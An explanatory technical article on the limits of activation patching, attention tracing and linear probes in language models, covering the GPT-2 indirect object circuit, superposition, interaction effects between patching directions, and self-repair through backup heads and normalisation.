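# Limits of Activation Patching, Attention Tracing and Linear Probes in Large Language Models

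## The three methods and what "distributed" can mean

Mechanistic interpretability researchers examine a neural network's internal values to learn how it computes its outputs. Three of their common tools for large language models are activation patching, attention tracing and linear probes. Activation patching replaces an internal value with one from another run and measures the change in output. Attention tracing follows the weights that govern how information moves between words. Linear probes are simple classifiers that predict a property from the model's internal state.

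All three methods usually examine one part of the model at a time. This works well if each part does one job, but often that isn't the case. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, argues that networks do not divide naturally into neurons, attention heads or layers, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) starts from the same problem. In such cases, researchers tend to call the computation "distributed", a word that covers several different situations.

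### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers for each token position. This vector is the residual stream. It begins as an encoding of the token and its position, and every layer adds something to it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, layer ℓ performs the update

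$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where h′ is the stream after the attention step. (The equation leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation.) Since each step is an addition, the final vector equals the starting vector plus everything that every component has added along the way. At the last position a matrix turns this vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the model converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

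The attention term is a sum over attention heads, which move information between token positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a wider layer of neurons, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back to the original size.

The number of parts grows quickly with model size. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the dimensions of Meta's Llama 3 family. *LIMINAL* (2025) gives those of DeepSeek V3, which replaces most of its MLPs with sets of smaller "expert" networks.

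| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Total heads | Pairs of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 12 | 144 | about 10,000 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | about 520,000 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 64 | 5,120 | about 13 million |
| DeepSeek V3 | 61 | 128 | 7,808 | about 30 million |
| Llama 3 405B | 126 | 128 | 16,128 | about 130 million |

Testing the 70B model's 5,120 attention heads one by one is feasible, but testing all 13 million pairs of heads is much harder. The model also has about 2.3 million MLP neurons.

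### Three measurements on one sentence

The natural next word after "After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) named this task indirect object identification and studied it in GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. "Mary" is the indirect object, and "John", which appears twice, is the subject. The paper's main score is the logit difference, which is the logit of the indirect object minus that of the subject. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the indirect object had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

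In *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the TransformerLens software library, GPT-2 small completes a nearly identical sentence. It gives "Mary" a logit of 18.09 (a probability of 70%) and "John" a logit of 15.35 (4.5%), and the word "the" ranks second. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for the same model on this task, probably because it counts completions like "the" as errors.

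**Activation patching** needs a second prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its internal activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt that differs in the detail under study. Here the second "John" becomes "Mary", so the right answer flips to "John".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation, such as the output of a single head, with its saved clean value.

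With LD for the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", the patching effect is

$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. For one pair of prompts in the TransformerLens tutorial, the clean difference is 3.34 and the corrupted one is −3.20. A patch that made the two names equally likely would score 3.20/6.54, or 0.49. The researcher repeats the third run for every head and looks for large effects. Copying from the corrupted run into the clean one instead can give a different answer.

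The choice of corrupted prompt determines what activation patching can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that swapping the two names' roles traces the identity and position of the indirect object, while replacing the second "John" with a third name, "Alice", traces whether the model registers a repeated name. A component that only represents "a name should come next" behaves the same in the clean and corrupted prompts, so patching it has no effect, no matter how much the model depends on it.

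**Attention tracing** needs only the one prompt. At each position t, a head computes a query vector q, and it compares this with a key vector k from each position up to and including t. A softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$A_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{u \le t}\exp(q_t \cdot k_u/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here d is the dimension of the head. A researcher reads the weights from the final "to", moves to the positions with the largest weights, and repeats this in earlier layers. Wang and colleagues found three heads that place an average weight of 0.59 on the indirect object, and four more that place 0.51 on the second mention of the subject. The researcher would therefore draw one line from "to" back to "Mary" and another to the second "John". The weights show how much a head takes from each position, but what the head adds to the residual stream also depends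 on two other matrices, which the weights don't include.

**A linear probe** needs many sentences, because it has to be trained. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method on image models. Their probe computes softmax(Wh + b) from a layer's activations h. With two classes this is logistic regression:

$$p(y=1 \mid h) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(w \cdot h + b))}$$

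To apply a linear probe here, a researcher could generate a few thousand sentences of the same form and label each by whether the repeated name comes first or second in the opening clause. They would then save the residual stream at the final "to" after some layer, fit w and b on most of the sentences, and score the probe on the rest. The model stays fixed, and Alain and Bengio compare their probes to thermometers. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, their probes' error fell from 94% at the earliest block to 31% at the last. A good score shows that the information is present in a linearly readable form, but not that later layers use it.

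### The circuit for indirect objects

Wang and colleagues went beyond a single sweep by working backwards from the output with path patching, a variant that lets a swapped value travel only along chosen routes between components. They found a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups that finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the other.

| Group | Heads | What they do in the example |
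|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | At "went", copy information about the preceding "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and produce the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the final "to", attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers away from that name |
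| Name mover heads | 3 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Attend to names as the name movers do, but lower their scores |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Take over if a researcher disables the name movers |

The counts include one duplicate token head and two induction heads with more diffuse attention than the rest.

The S-inhibition heads send two signals, the subject's name and its position, which Wang and colleagues separated by patching in outputs from altered sentences. The logit difference was approximately 2.31 × (position signal) + 0.99 × (name signal), where each signal is 1 when intact and −1 when inverted. The heads therefore mostly convey the position of "John".

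If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. Adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" raised the rate at which the model preferred the subject from 0.7% to 23%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%.

To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside it, replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences about three unrelated people. The model kept 87% of the logit difference. This is good evidence that the circuit's 26 heads account for most of the attention heads' contribution to this task, in one small model and on 15 sentence templates. The test left the MLPs intact, and their role remained largely unexplained.

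### Four senses of "distributed"

**Redundant copies** are parts that can each do the same job, so losing one changes little. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads made up the loss. The MLPs behaved somewhat similarly. Removing any single MLP after the first left performance good, while removing all of them destroyed it. That pattern fits redundant copies, but it also fits many MLPs each making a small contribution, if performance can tolerate a small drop in the total. Single ablations cannot distinguish these two explanations.

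Restoring one component at a time can miss components that matter only jointly. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a toy circuit in which component C responds only if both A and B are in their correct state. Restoring A alone in a corrupted run has no effect because B is still wrong, and restoring B alone fails for the same reason. A sweep of single components therefore scores both at zero, even though the behaviour needs both. Copying corrupted values into the clean run would reveal them, but this method misses redundant components. In large models, the main difficulty is the number of head pairs to test.

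**A feature can be spread over many neurons or directions.** A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in French". Researchers often picture it as a direction in the space of activations, which need not line up with any single neuron. In the mildest case, the features are perpendicular directions that don't line up with individual neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) gives the example of two features represented by two neurons. If the representation is rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but no information is lost and a linear probe can still read each feature perfectly.

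Superposition is harder to deal with. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, use the word to mean that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. They trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active together, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network represented all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon. These directions overlap, so reading one feature picks up some of the others, but this does little harm if they are rarely active at once. Shi and colleagues adopt a formal definition that requires the direction of every feature in a set to overlap with that of at least one other, and a single decoder to recover all their values to within a fixed tolerance.

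In Elhage and colleagues' smallest example, two independent features, each equal to 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, share one number, h = f₁ − f₂. A decoder that reads positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second is wrong only when both are active. It explains a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 95% when p is 0.05. The best linear decoder explains exactly half, however rare the features are. A linear probe can therefore score poorly even when a nonlinear decoder could recover almost all the information. It is uncertain how far this applies to full-sized models, and Elhage and colleagues themselves thought it very unclear what to generalise from their toy networks. One response is to use sparse dictionaries, which try to recover the overlapping features of real models.

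Work can be **spread over layers and tokens**, as in the circuit for indirect objects. That circuit runs from "went" to the second "John" to the final "to", and each stage depends on the one before. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg looked for the same pattern in how two larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, recall facts (*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, 2026). Their running example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", with the answer "German".

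They first find the earliest layer after which the representation of "Angela Merkel" needs no further processing for the model to answer correctly. Then they look for layers they can skip, by passing the output of one chosen layer straight to the next chosen one and filling the layers in between with activations from a prompt about Bill Gates. For most facts, the smallest set of layers that still produced the answer contained more than one layer, and it often had gaps. Most facts also had at least one alternative set, usually deeper and longer. That would make factual recall distributed in two senses. The evidence for the alternative sets is weaker, because the procedure feeds layers inputs they would not normally receive. It shows only that those layers can produce the answer, and they may not do so in an ordinary run.

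### Two readings of a null result

A patching sweep may find no important head, a probe may score no better than chance, or the heads that stand out may form no intelligible pattern. Such a result could mean that the model has an organised mechanism that the method cannot detect. It could also mean that the tool or the analysis is at fault, perhaps because the corrupted prompt was poorly chosen, the metric hid the effect, or the threshold let noise through. In that case, the result is not evidence of hidden structure.

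The name movers illustrate the first reading. The 5% drop makes them look almost unimportant. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads only because they repeated their path patching after the ablation.

Zhang and Nanda documented the second on the same task. They patched every head in GPT-2 small, first with the names swapped and then with random noise added to the second "John", and flagged any head whose effect lay two standard deviations from the mean. When they used the probability of the right answer as the metric, they flagged one of the three name movers and neither of the two main duplicate token heads with the names swapped. With noise, they flagged no name movers and one duplicate token head. The model was the same, so the difference must come from the procedure. Noise even made one helpful head look harmful, and Zhang and Nanda suspect that it pushes the model into states outside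 its normal range.

Other results fit either reading. Wang and colleagues also tested whether their circuit and the full model behave similarly when the same heads are ablated in both. They did when the ablated heads were random sets or whole groups. But a search for the most damaging set found a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, and the sets it found mixed heads from several groups in no obvious pattern. There may be a further mechanism outside the 26 heads, or the search may have found combinations of ablations that break the model in unnatural ways. Wang and colleagues left the question to future work.

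## What activation patching measures when components interact

Patching can run in two directions. Denoising copies a clean activation into a corrupted run, as in the earlier "Mary" and "John" example, and measures how much of the behaviour returns. Noising copies a corrupted activation into the clean run and measures how much of the behaviour disappears. Heimersheim and Nanda describe denoising as testing whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising as testing whether it is necessary to maintain it.

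The two directions of patching would give the same number if every component added a fixed amount to the output, but in real models the numbers often differ. The difference is an interaction effect, which measures how much a component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model.

### Four runs and one formula

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derive this gap using causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that splits an effect into the parts that travel along different routes. Write a for the clean prompt, a′ for the corrupted prompt, M for the component and Y for the output score, such as the logit difference. The component can take its clean or its corrupted value, and so can everything else, which gives four possible runs:

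| | Component clean | Component corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| **Everything else clean** | Y(a) | Y(a, M(a′)) |
| **Everything else corrupted** | Y(a′, M(a)) | Y(a′) |

Denoising compares the two runs in the bottom row, and its result is the pure indirect effect (PIE). Noising compares the two in the top row, and its result is the natural indirect effect (NIE):

$$\mathrm{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$$

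$$\mathrm{NIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))$$

Subtracting the first from the second gives the interaction term:

$$\mathrm{INT} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')$$

So NIE = PIE + INT. This is plain algebra, and it holds for any component of any model.

The word "pure" can mislead, because denoising measures what a component does while the rest of the model processes the corrupted prompt, which is not the component's normal situation. If a researcher swaps the labels "clean" and "corrupted", each estimate turns into the other with its sign reversed, and INT stays the same. Each direction therefore gives the component's effect against one background, and there is no algebraic reason to prefer either.

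### Toy cases

Suppose the output depends on a few components, all of them clean in the clean run and corrupted in the corrupted run. The output is 1 when a behaviour works and 0 when it fails.

The first case is an OR of two components, A and B, where either is enough to produce the behaviour. Restoring A in the corrupted run brings the behaviour back, so denoising gives 1. Corrupting A in the clean run changes nothing because B is still intact, so noising gives 0. The interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

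An AND needs both parts to produce its output, like the earlier toy circuit of A, B and C. Denoising A alone therefore has an effect of 0, noising A alone has an effect of 1, and the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1.

| Rule | Denoising one part | Noising one part | INT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two parts is enough (OR) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| The behaviour needs both parts (AND) | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Each of two parts adds half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
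| Any two of three parts are enough | 0 | 0 | 0 |

ORs arise when components work in parallel, and ANDs often arise when one component feeds another. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Noising finds the head, the neuron and both words. Denoising finds only the neuron, because restoring either the head or "Peace" leaves the other corrupted. Restoring the neuron works even though everything before it is still corrupted, because its saved value reflects the clean input.

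In the last row of the table, any two of three parts are enough to produce the behaviour. Corrupting one part leaves two, so the behaviour persists, and restoring only one part is not enough to bring it back. Both directions and the interaction term therefore give 0, although the behaviour depends entirely on these three parts. Running both directions exposes simple ORs and ANDs but can still miss a mechanism that tolerates some losses and needs more than one part. Corrupting two parts together would reveal it.

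### Why transformers interact

In a transformer, the residual stream carries the output of earlier layers past each attention head and MLP, and the other heads in the same layer add their own outputs to it. Patching one head leaves these other contributions unchanged, so later layers receive the sum of the patched contribution and the unpatched remainder.

Components that add their outputs to the residual stream interact because the computation downstream is nonlinear. Attention uses a softmax, MLPs apply a nonlinear function, and layer normalisation rescales the whole vector according to its size, which makes a given contribution count for less when the rest of the stream is large. If everything downstream were affine (a linear function plus a constant), each contribution would have the same effect whatever the others were.

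Vaidyanathan and colleagues show how much interaction to expect when the changes are small. Let Ψ be the function from the residual stream at some layer to the output score. Let δ_M be the difference between the component's clean and corrupted outputs, and δ_B the same difference for the bypass. The four runs evaluate Ψ at four points: the corrupted stream, that stream plus δ_M, plus δ_B, and plus both. Expanding Ψ around the corrupted stream, the constant and first-order terms cancel, which leaves

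$$\mathrm{INT} \approx \delta_M^{\top} H\, \delta_B$$

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, a measure of its curvature. In one dimension with Ψ(z) = z², starting from z = 0 with changes of 1 and 2, the four scores are 0, 1, 4 and 9, and INT is 9 − 1 − 4 + 0 = 4. Halving both changes cuts it to 1. Prompts that differ more usually produce larger changes in both the component and the bypass, so interaction tends to grow with the distance between them. It can still be zero if the two changes don't meet in a direction where Ψ curves.

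In a test on six heads of the indirect object circuit, moving each head's output gradually from its clean to its corrupted value changed INT in proportion to the distance moved. INT became more negative for a name mover head and more positive for an S-inhibition head.

When H is zero, the approximation gives no interaction, and the paper argues that H is zero for the compiled transformers used in some benchmarks. But to guarantee that there is no interaction, the function has to be affine over the whole region that the four runs cover. For example, a neuron that outputs max(0, z − 1), where z is the number of clean parts out of two, has no curvature at z = 0. It still computes an AND, with an interaction of 1, because the second clean part takes z past the kink at z = 1.

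The choice of output score matters too. Suppose two components each add 2 to the logit difference between two possible answers, without affecting each other. Measured in logits, denoising and noising both give 2 and there is no interaction. Measured in probability, the result depends on the starting point:

| Logit difference in the corrupted run | Denoising | Noising | INT |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.10 | 0.38 | +0.28 |
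| 0 | 0.38 | 0.10 | −0.28 |

The same pair of components looks like a partial AND in one case and a partial OR in the other. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference partly because it is a linear function of the final residual stream, apart from layer normalisation. Using it removes the nonlinearity of the final softmax, but not that of the layers in between.

### How much the two directions disagree

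To see whether this matters in practice, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked every attention head twice, by average denoising effect and by average noising effect, and computed the rank correlation between the two lists. A value of 1 means the orders are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

The correlation was 0.996 for subject–verb agreement, where the corrupted prompt changes one word from singular to plural. It was only 0.15 for indirect object identification in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for Greater-Than in GPT-2 XL. In Greater-Than, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. For these last two tasks, a head's rank in one direction barely predicts its rank in the other.

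These figures do not fall steadily with model size. The two lowest come from different tasks, and the lowest for indirect objects is for GPT-2 medium rather than a larger model. Within one task, the choice of prompts clearly affects the correlation. In the first version of the paper, from June 2026, the correlation for indirect objects was 0.92 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.51 when it used three unrelated names.

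Choosing very similar prompts can reduce the interaction, but it also hides the components that behave the same way on both. The first version of the paper reports that swapping the names removed most of the interaction, and that the resulting rankings would have left out the duplicate token, previous token and induction heads.

### The indirect object circuit, head by head

The detailed results for GPT-2 small use 1,000 pairs of prompts. Each corrupted prompt keeps the sentence template and replaces the names with three unrelated ones, so no name repeats. In the table, L9H9 means layer 9, head 9, with both numbered from zero. The ranks are out of 144 heads.

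| Head | Group | Denoising | Rank | Noising | Rank | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | 1 | 0.294 | 12 | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | 2 | −0.473 | 142 | −1.558 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 133 | 1.214 | 1 | +1.236 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 19 | 1.082 | 2 | +1.062 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 | 63 | 0.544 | 5 | +0.544 |
| L4H11 | Previous token | 0.001 | 62 | 0.451 | 7 | +0.451 |
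| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 144 | −1.249 | 144 | +0.365 |

L9H9 has by far the largest denoising effect, nearly nine times its noising effect. Its clean output alone pushes a corrupted run strongly towards "Mary", but corrupting it in a clean run lowers the score only slightly because other heads compensate for most of the loss. The contrast is starker for L9H6, which ranks second by denoising. Corrupting it in a clean run improves the score, so it ranks among the three most harmful heads in the model by noising.

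Heads earlier in the circuit show the opposite pattern. L8H6 ranks first by noising and 133rd by denoising. It helps the name movers avoid the repeated name, which is useful only if "Mary" is there to copy. In the corrupted run the sentence is about three other people, so restoring L8H6 alone can't bring "Mary" back, much as restoring only one input of an AND has no effect.

A researcher using only noising would underrate the name movers, and one using only denoising would miss most of the components that direct them. Average effects also hide large variation between prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompts is larger than its mean.

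### Groups of components

Researchers usually measure components one at a time and then ablate a whole set to test a circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the cost of ablating a set equals the sum of the individual noising effects plus an interaction for every subset of two or more members. For two components, the extra term is the joint cost minus the two separate costs. It is positive for an OR, where the behaviour fails only after both losses, and negative for an AND, where the first loss has already done the damage. (These signs are the reverse of those for INT in the toy cases.)

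Ablating the MLP in layer 1 of GPT-2 small lowers the Greater-Than score by 0.374, and ablating the one in layer 2 lowers it by 0.517. Ablating both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate drops. Each MLP partly compensates for the loss of the other, so ablating them separately understates their combined effect. In the indirect object circuit, ablating S-inhibition head L8H6 and induction head L5H5 together lowers the score by 0.503 less than the sum of their separate drops. This fits the account of Wang and colleagues, in which the induction heads supply information to the S-inhibition heads.

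Ablating a larger set of heads can do less damage than ablating a smaller one, which can look paradoxical. In GPT-2 small, ablating all 144 heads lowers the logit difference by 3.68, while ablating only the 26 heads of the circuit lowers it by about 4.75.

Only attention heads move information between positions, so when all 144 carry outputs from a sentence about other people, no information about Mary or John reaches the final "to", and the model has no basis for preferring either name. The drop of 3.68 is therefore roughly the model's whole logit difference. Ablating only the circuit lowers the logit difference by about 1.07 more, so the model prefers "John". The other 118 heads still process the original sentence, and their combined effect without the circuit favours the wrong name, perhaps because "John" appears twice. Ablating those heads as well removes this effect.

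By this measure, the circuit accounts for 129% of the behaviour. The 26 individual noising effects add up to even more, 566%. None of these figures is a share of the behaviour in the ordinary sense. A circuit whose ablation completely destroys the behaviour may still leave out heads that affect it.

Effects also fail to add up in other models. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) compares the five heads that most clearly perform induction, the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, with a much larger group of connected heads. Ablating the five removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the model's benefit from repetition, depending on the model. In the four models where the five heads mattered on their own, the effect of ablating them plus the effect of ablating the rest of the group was well over the effect of ablating the whole group.

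### Using both directions to sort connections

Noising finds ANDs and denoising finds ORs, so comparing their results can help tell the two apart. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this for the connections between components. A connection that only noising finds belongs to an AND, one that only denoising finds belongs to an OR, and one that both find makes an additive contribution. Using both methods takes about twice as many runs as using one, but far fewer than testing every combination.

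They tested the sorting on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small by removing one or two connections into the same component. Removing two supposed AND connections did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one supposed OR connection did little damage. Removing two additive connections did clearly more damage than removing one. As expected, the ORs mostly joined components with the same function, and the ANDs joined components with different functions.

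Their analysis also shows a weakness of faithfulness as a test. A circuit can reproduce the model's behaviour with only one branch of each OR, so a search that rewards small, faithful circuits favours dropping redundant branches. Which branch remains may depend on the order of the search or its random starting point. Chen and colleagues combined both directions and found circuits that were about as faithful as those from noising alone, but varied less between random seeds and did more damage when removed.

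The sorting puts additive connections in the wrong class if one direction returns many more connections than the other, so the two circuits are kept at about the same size. The proportions also depend on the search method. In GPT-2, one method found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and additive connections, while another found far more additive ones, so the proportions should not be read as facts about the model. The theory also assumes that the component receiving the connections feeds directly into the output, which is rarely true in a deep network.

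### The cost of searching groups

Detecting the "any two of three" case requires patching components in groups, and the number of groups grows very quickly with group size. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads but 487,344 triples, and Llama 3 70B has about 13.1 million pairs but 22 billion triples. At 100 patched runs per second, an optimistic rate for a model of that size, testing all the Llama pairs on a single prompt would take 36 hours, and testing all the triples would take seven years. These counts leave out MLPs and separate token positions.

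Even in GPT-2 small, testing heads in pairs can miss an interaction. Head L11H2, a backup name mover, has almost no interaction with L9H9 alone (0.008), so a search through all pairs that include L9H9 would miss it. But when Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated all three name movers together, L11H2's interaction with the group was 0.596, enough to change its effect from lowering the score by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24.

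One way around the problem is to ablate many components at once. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that removing single heads made little difference on most samples. It therefore ablates 75% of the heads at a time to reduce the influence of interactions. Ablation rates above 50% required fewer heads to reach a given level of faithfulness than lower rates did.

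The toy case suggests why random group ablation can help. If each of the other two parts is intact half the time, exactly one of them is intact in half of all runs, and in those runs the third part decides the outcome. Its average effect would then be 0.5, whereas both single-part tests gave 0. The drawback is that the model is badly damaged in most of these runs, and a head that matters in that state may not matter in normal use.

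*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses random masking to find interactions. It runs a model many times with different random subsets of its inputs hidden, trains a set of decision trees to predict the output from which inputs were hidden, and extracts the important interactions from the trees. It needs about a tenth as many model runs as an earlier method, SPEX, which needed about 20,000 to find interactions of up to five features among 100.

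The method's efficiency depends on two assumptions, that few interactions matter and that important interactions among many elements contain important interactions among fewer of them. In tests on sentiment analysis and image captioning, more than 80% of the subsets formed by dropping one member from the strongest interactions were also among the strongest. Those tests measured interactions between words or image patches, but Butler and colleagues also applied the method to attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B. It let them remove more heads than a linear model that gives each head a single score did. They also found that interactions within a layer became more important in deeper layers. These results are encouraging, but a mechanism made only of large interactions would be difficult to find this way because no smaller ones would guide the search.

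### Interaction as a diagnostic

Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose using interaction as a diagnostic rather than trying to remove it from measurements. A large value indicates that a component's score depends on the prompts and on the state of other components, and that a ranking of single components may miss part of the mechanism. A negative INT suggests that other components can do the same job, and a positive one suggests that the component depends on others. Computing INT for one component takes only the four runs.

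The warning is more reliable than the interpretation. Five of the eight backup name movers have a negative INT, and the sign does not predict which of the eight respond when the name movers are removed. L11H2 responds most strongly but has an INT of only 0.002, while L10H10 has an INT of −0.368 but no measurable interaction with the name movers as a group.

These patterns were recognisable because Wang and colleagues had already worked out what the heads do, partly by ablating them in groups. The circuit is also unusually clearly divided, with separate sets of heads for separate jobs. When each component takes part in several functions, the interaction term for two components combines several relationships into one number. Positive and negative effects can cancel, so a value near zero may mean either that the components are independent or that they interact in conflicting ways. When computation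 is spread across many components, a large interaction term can show that single-component scores are unreliable, but it may not show how the computation is organised.

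## Backup components and self-repair

A component can contribute heavily to the right answer and still look unimportant when a researcher ablates it, because the contributions of other components change in response. Researchers call this self-repair. It is one source of the interaction effects described above, including the strongly negative one for the name mover L9H9.

Researchers measure self-repair by comparing a component's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is the amount the component's own output adds to the logit of the right answer, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is the change in that logit when a researcher ablates the component and lets the later layers respond. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the later layers have compensated for the other 0.3.

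A later component could make up for the loss by adding more to the logit than it did before, as a backup would. Alternatively, a later component that normally subtracts from the logit could subtract less because the signal it counteracted is gone. Both can have the same total effect, and much of the disagreement about self-repair is over which one happens.

### From backup heads to the Hydra effect

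The backup name movers in GPT-2 small were the first clear example. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, set the three name movers to zero on their own prompts, and the logit difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29, or 11% (against 5% for Wang and colleagues). They also measured how much each group of heads added directly to the logit difference:

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed |
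|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backup name movers | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |

The backup heads gained 1.11 and the other 133 heads gained 1.17, so about half of the compensation came from outside the backup group. Those 133 heads include the two negative name movers, and part of their gain may come from these two lowering the right name's score less. If so, both kinds of response occur in the same circuit.

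Removing the eight backup heads alone lowered the logit difference by 0.30. Removing all eleven heads together lowered it by 1.30, about twice the 0.67 total from removing each head separately.

Wang and colleagues suspected that backup components resulted from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so could lead it to develop them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ruled this out as a general explanation by finding self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and replaced the output of one whole layer at a time with its output on other prompts.

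McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because ablation removes the direct effect and can also disrupt later layers that use the layer's output. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute more. The researchers called this compensation the Hydra effect.

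They also found late MLPs that lowered the logit of the model's preferred answer, and lowered it less when the attention layer promoting that answer was removed. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Direct effect predicted compensation best at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance. Almost all of the compensation at that layer came from MLPs lowering the logit less, and hardly any came from attention heads taking over.

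McGrath and colleagues illustrate the difference with a toy model whose output is x + f, where x normally equals some value u. If f is always −x, the output is 0 with or without x. If f is 0 while x is present and u when it is missing, the output is always u. Ablating x has no total effect in either case, but f acts as a backup for x only in the second.

### Normalisation and anti-erasure neurons

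*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) tested for self-repair after ablating single heads on ordinary text. The experiments covered several models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 7B, and focused on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. Self-repair occurred when many of the heads in later layers were ablated, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and ablating a helpful head sometimes improved the prediction.

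Self-repair also appeared for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, which has no attention heads or MLPs downstream of them. The only remaining step that could respond is the final layer normalisation. It divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to the length of the vector. If a head's output points roughly the same way as the rest of the stream, removing it shortens the vector. S falls to a smaller value S′, and everything left in the stream counts for more. With DE for the head's direct effect, the logit changes by

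$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

Suppose the right answer has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. Ablating the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The drop is less than half of the expected 0.5, even though no other component has changed its output.

On average, normalisation restored about 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as rough, because the ratio is often extreme on single tokens and they had to cap it between 0% and 100%. The type of ablation also matters. For one head in Pythia-160M, S fell on 91% of the selected tokens when they replaced the head's output with values from other text, and on all of them when they set it to zero.

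In the second mechanism, MLP neurons cancel part of what an earlier head adds. If the head adds 1 to a logit and a neuron then subtracts 0.7, the net contribution is 0.3. Ablating the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. In Llama 7B, they ablated a head in layer 30 and looked at the 11,008 neurons of the final MLP. In more than 40% of cases, a single neuron compensated for at least 10% of the head's direct effect.

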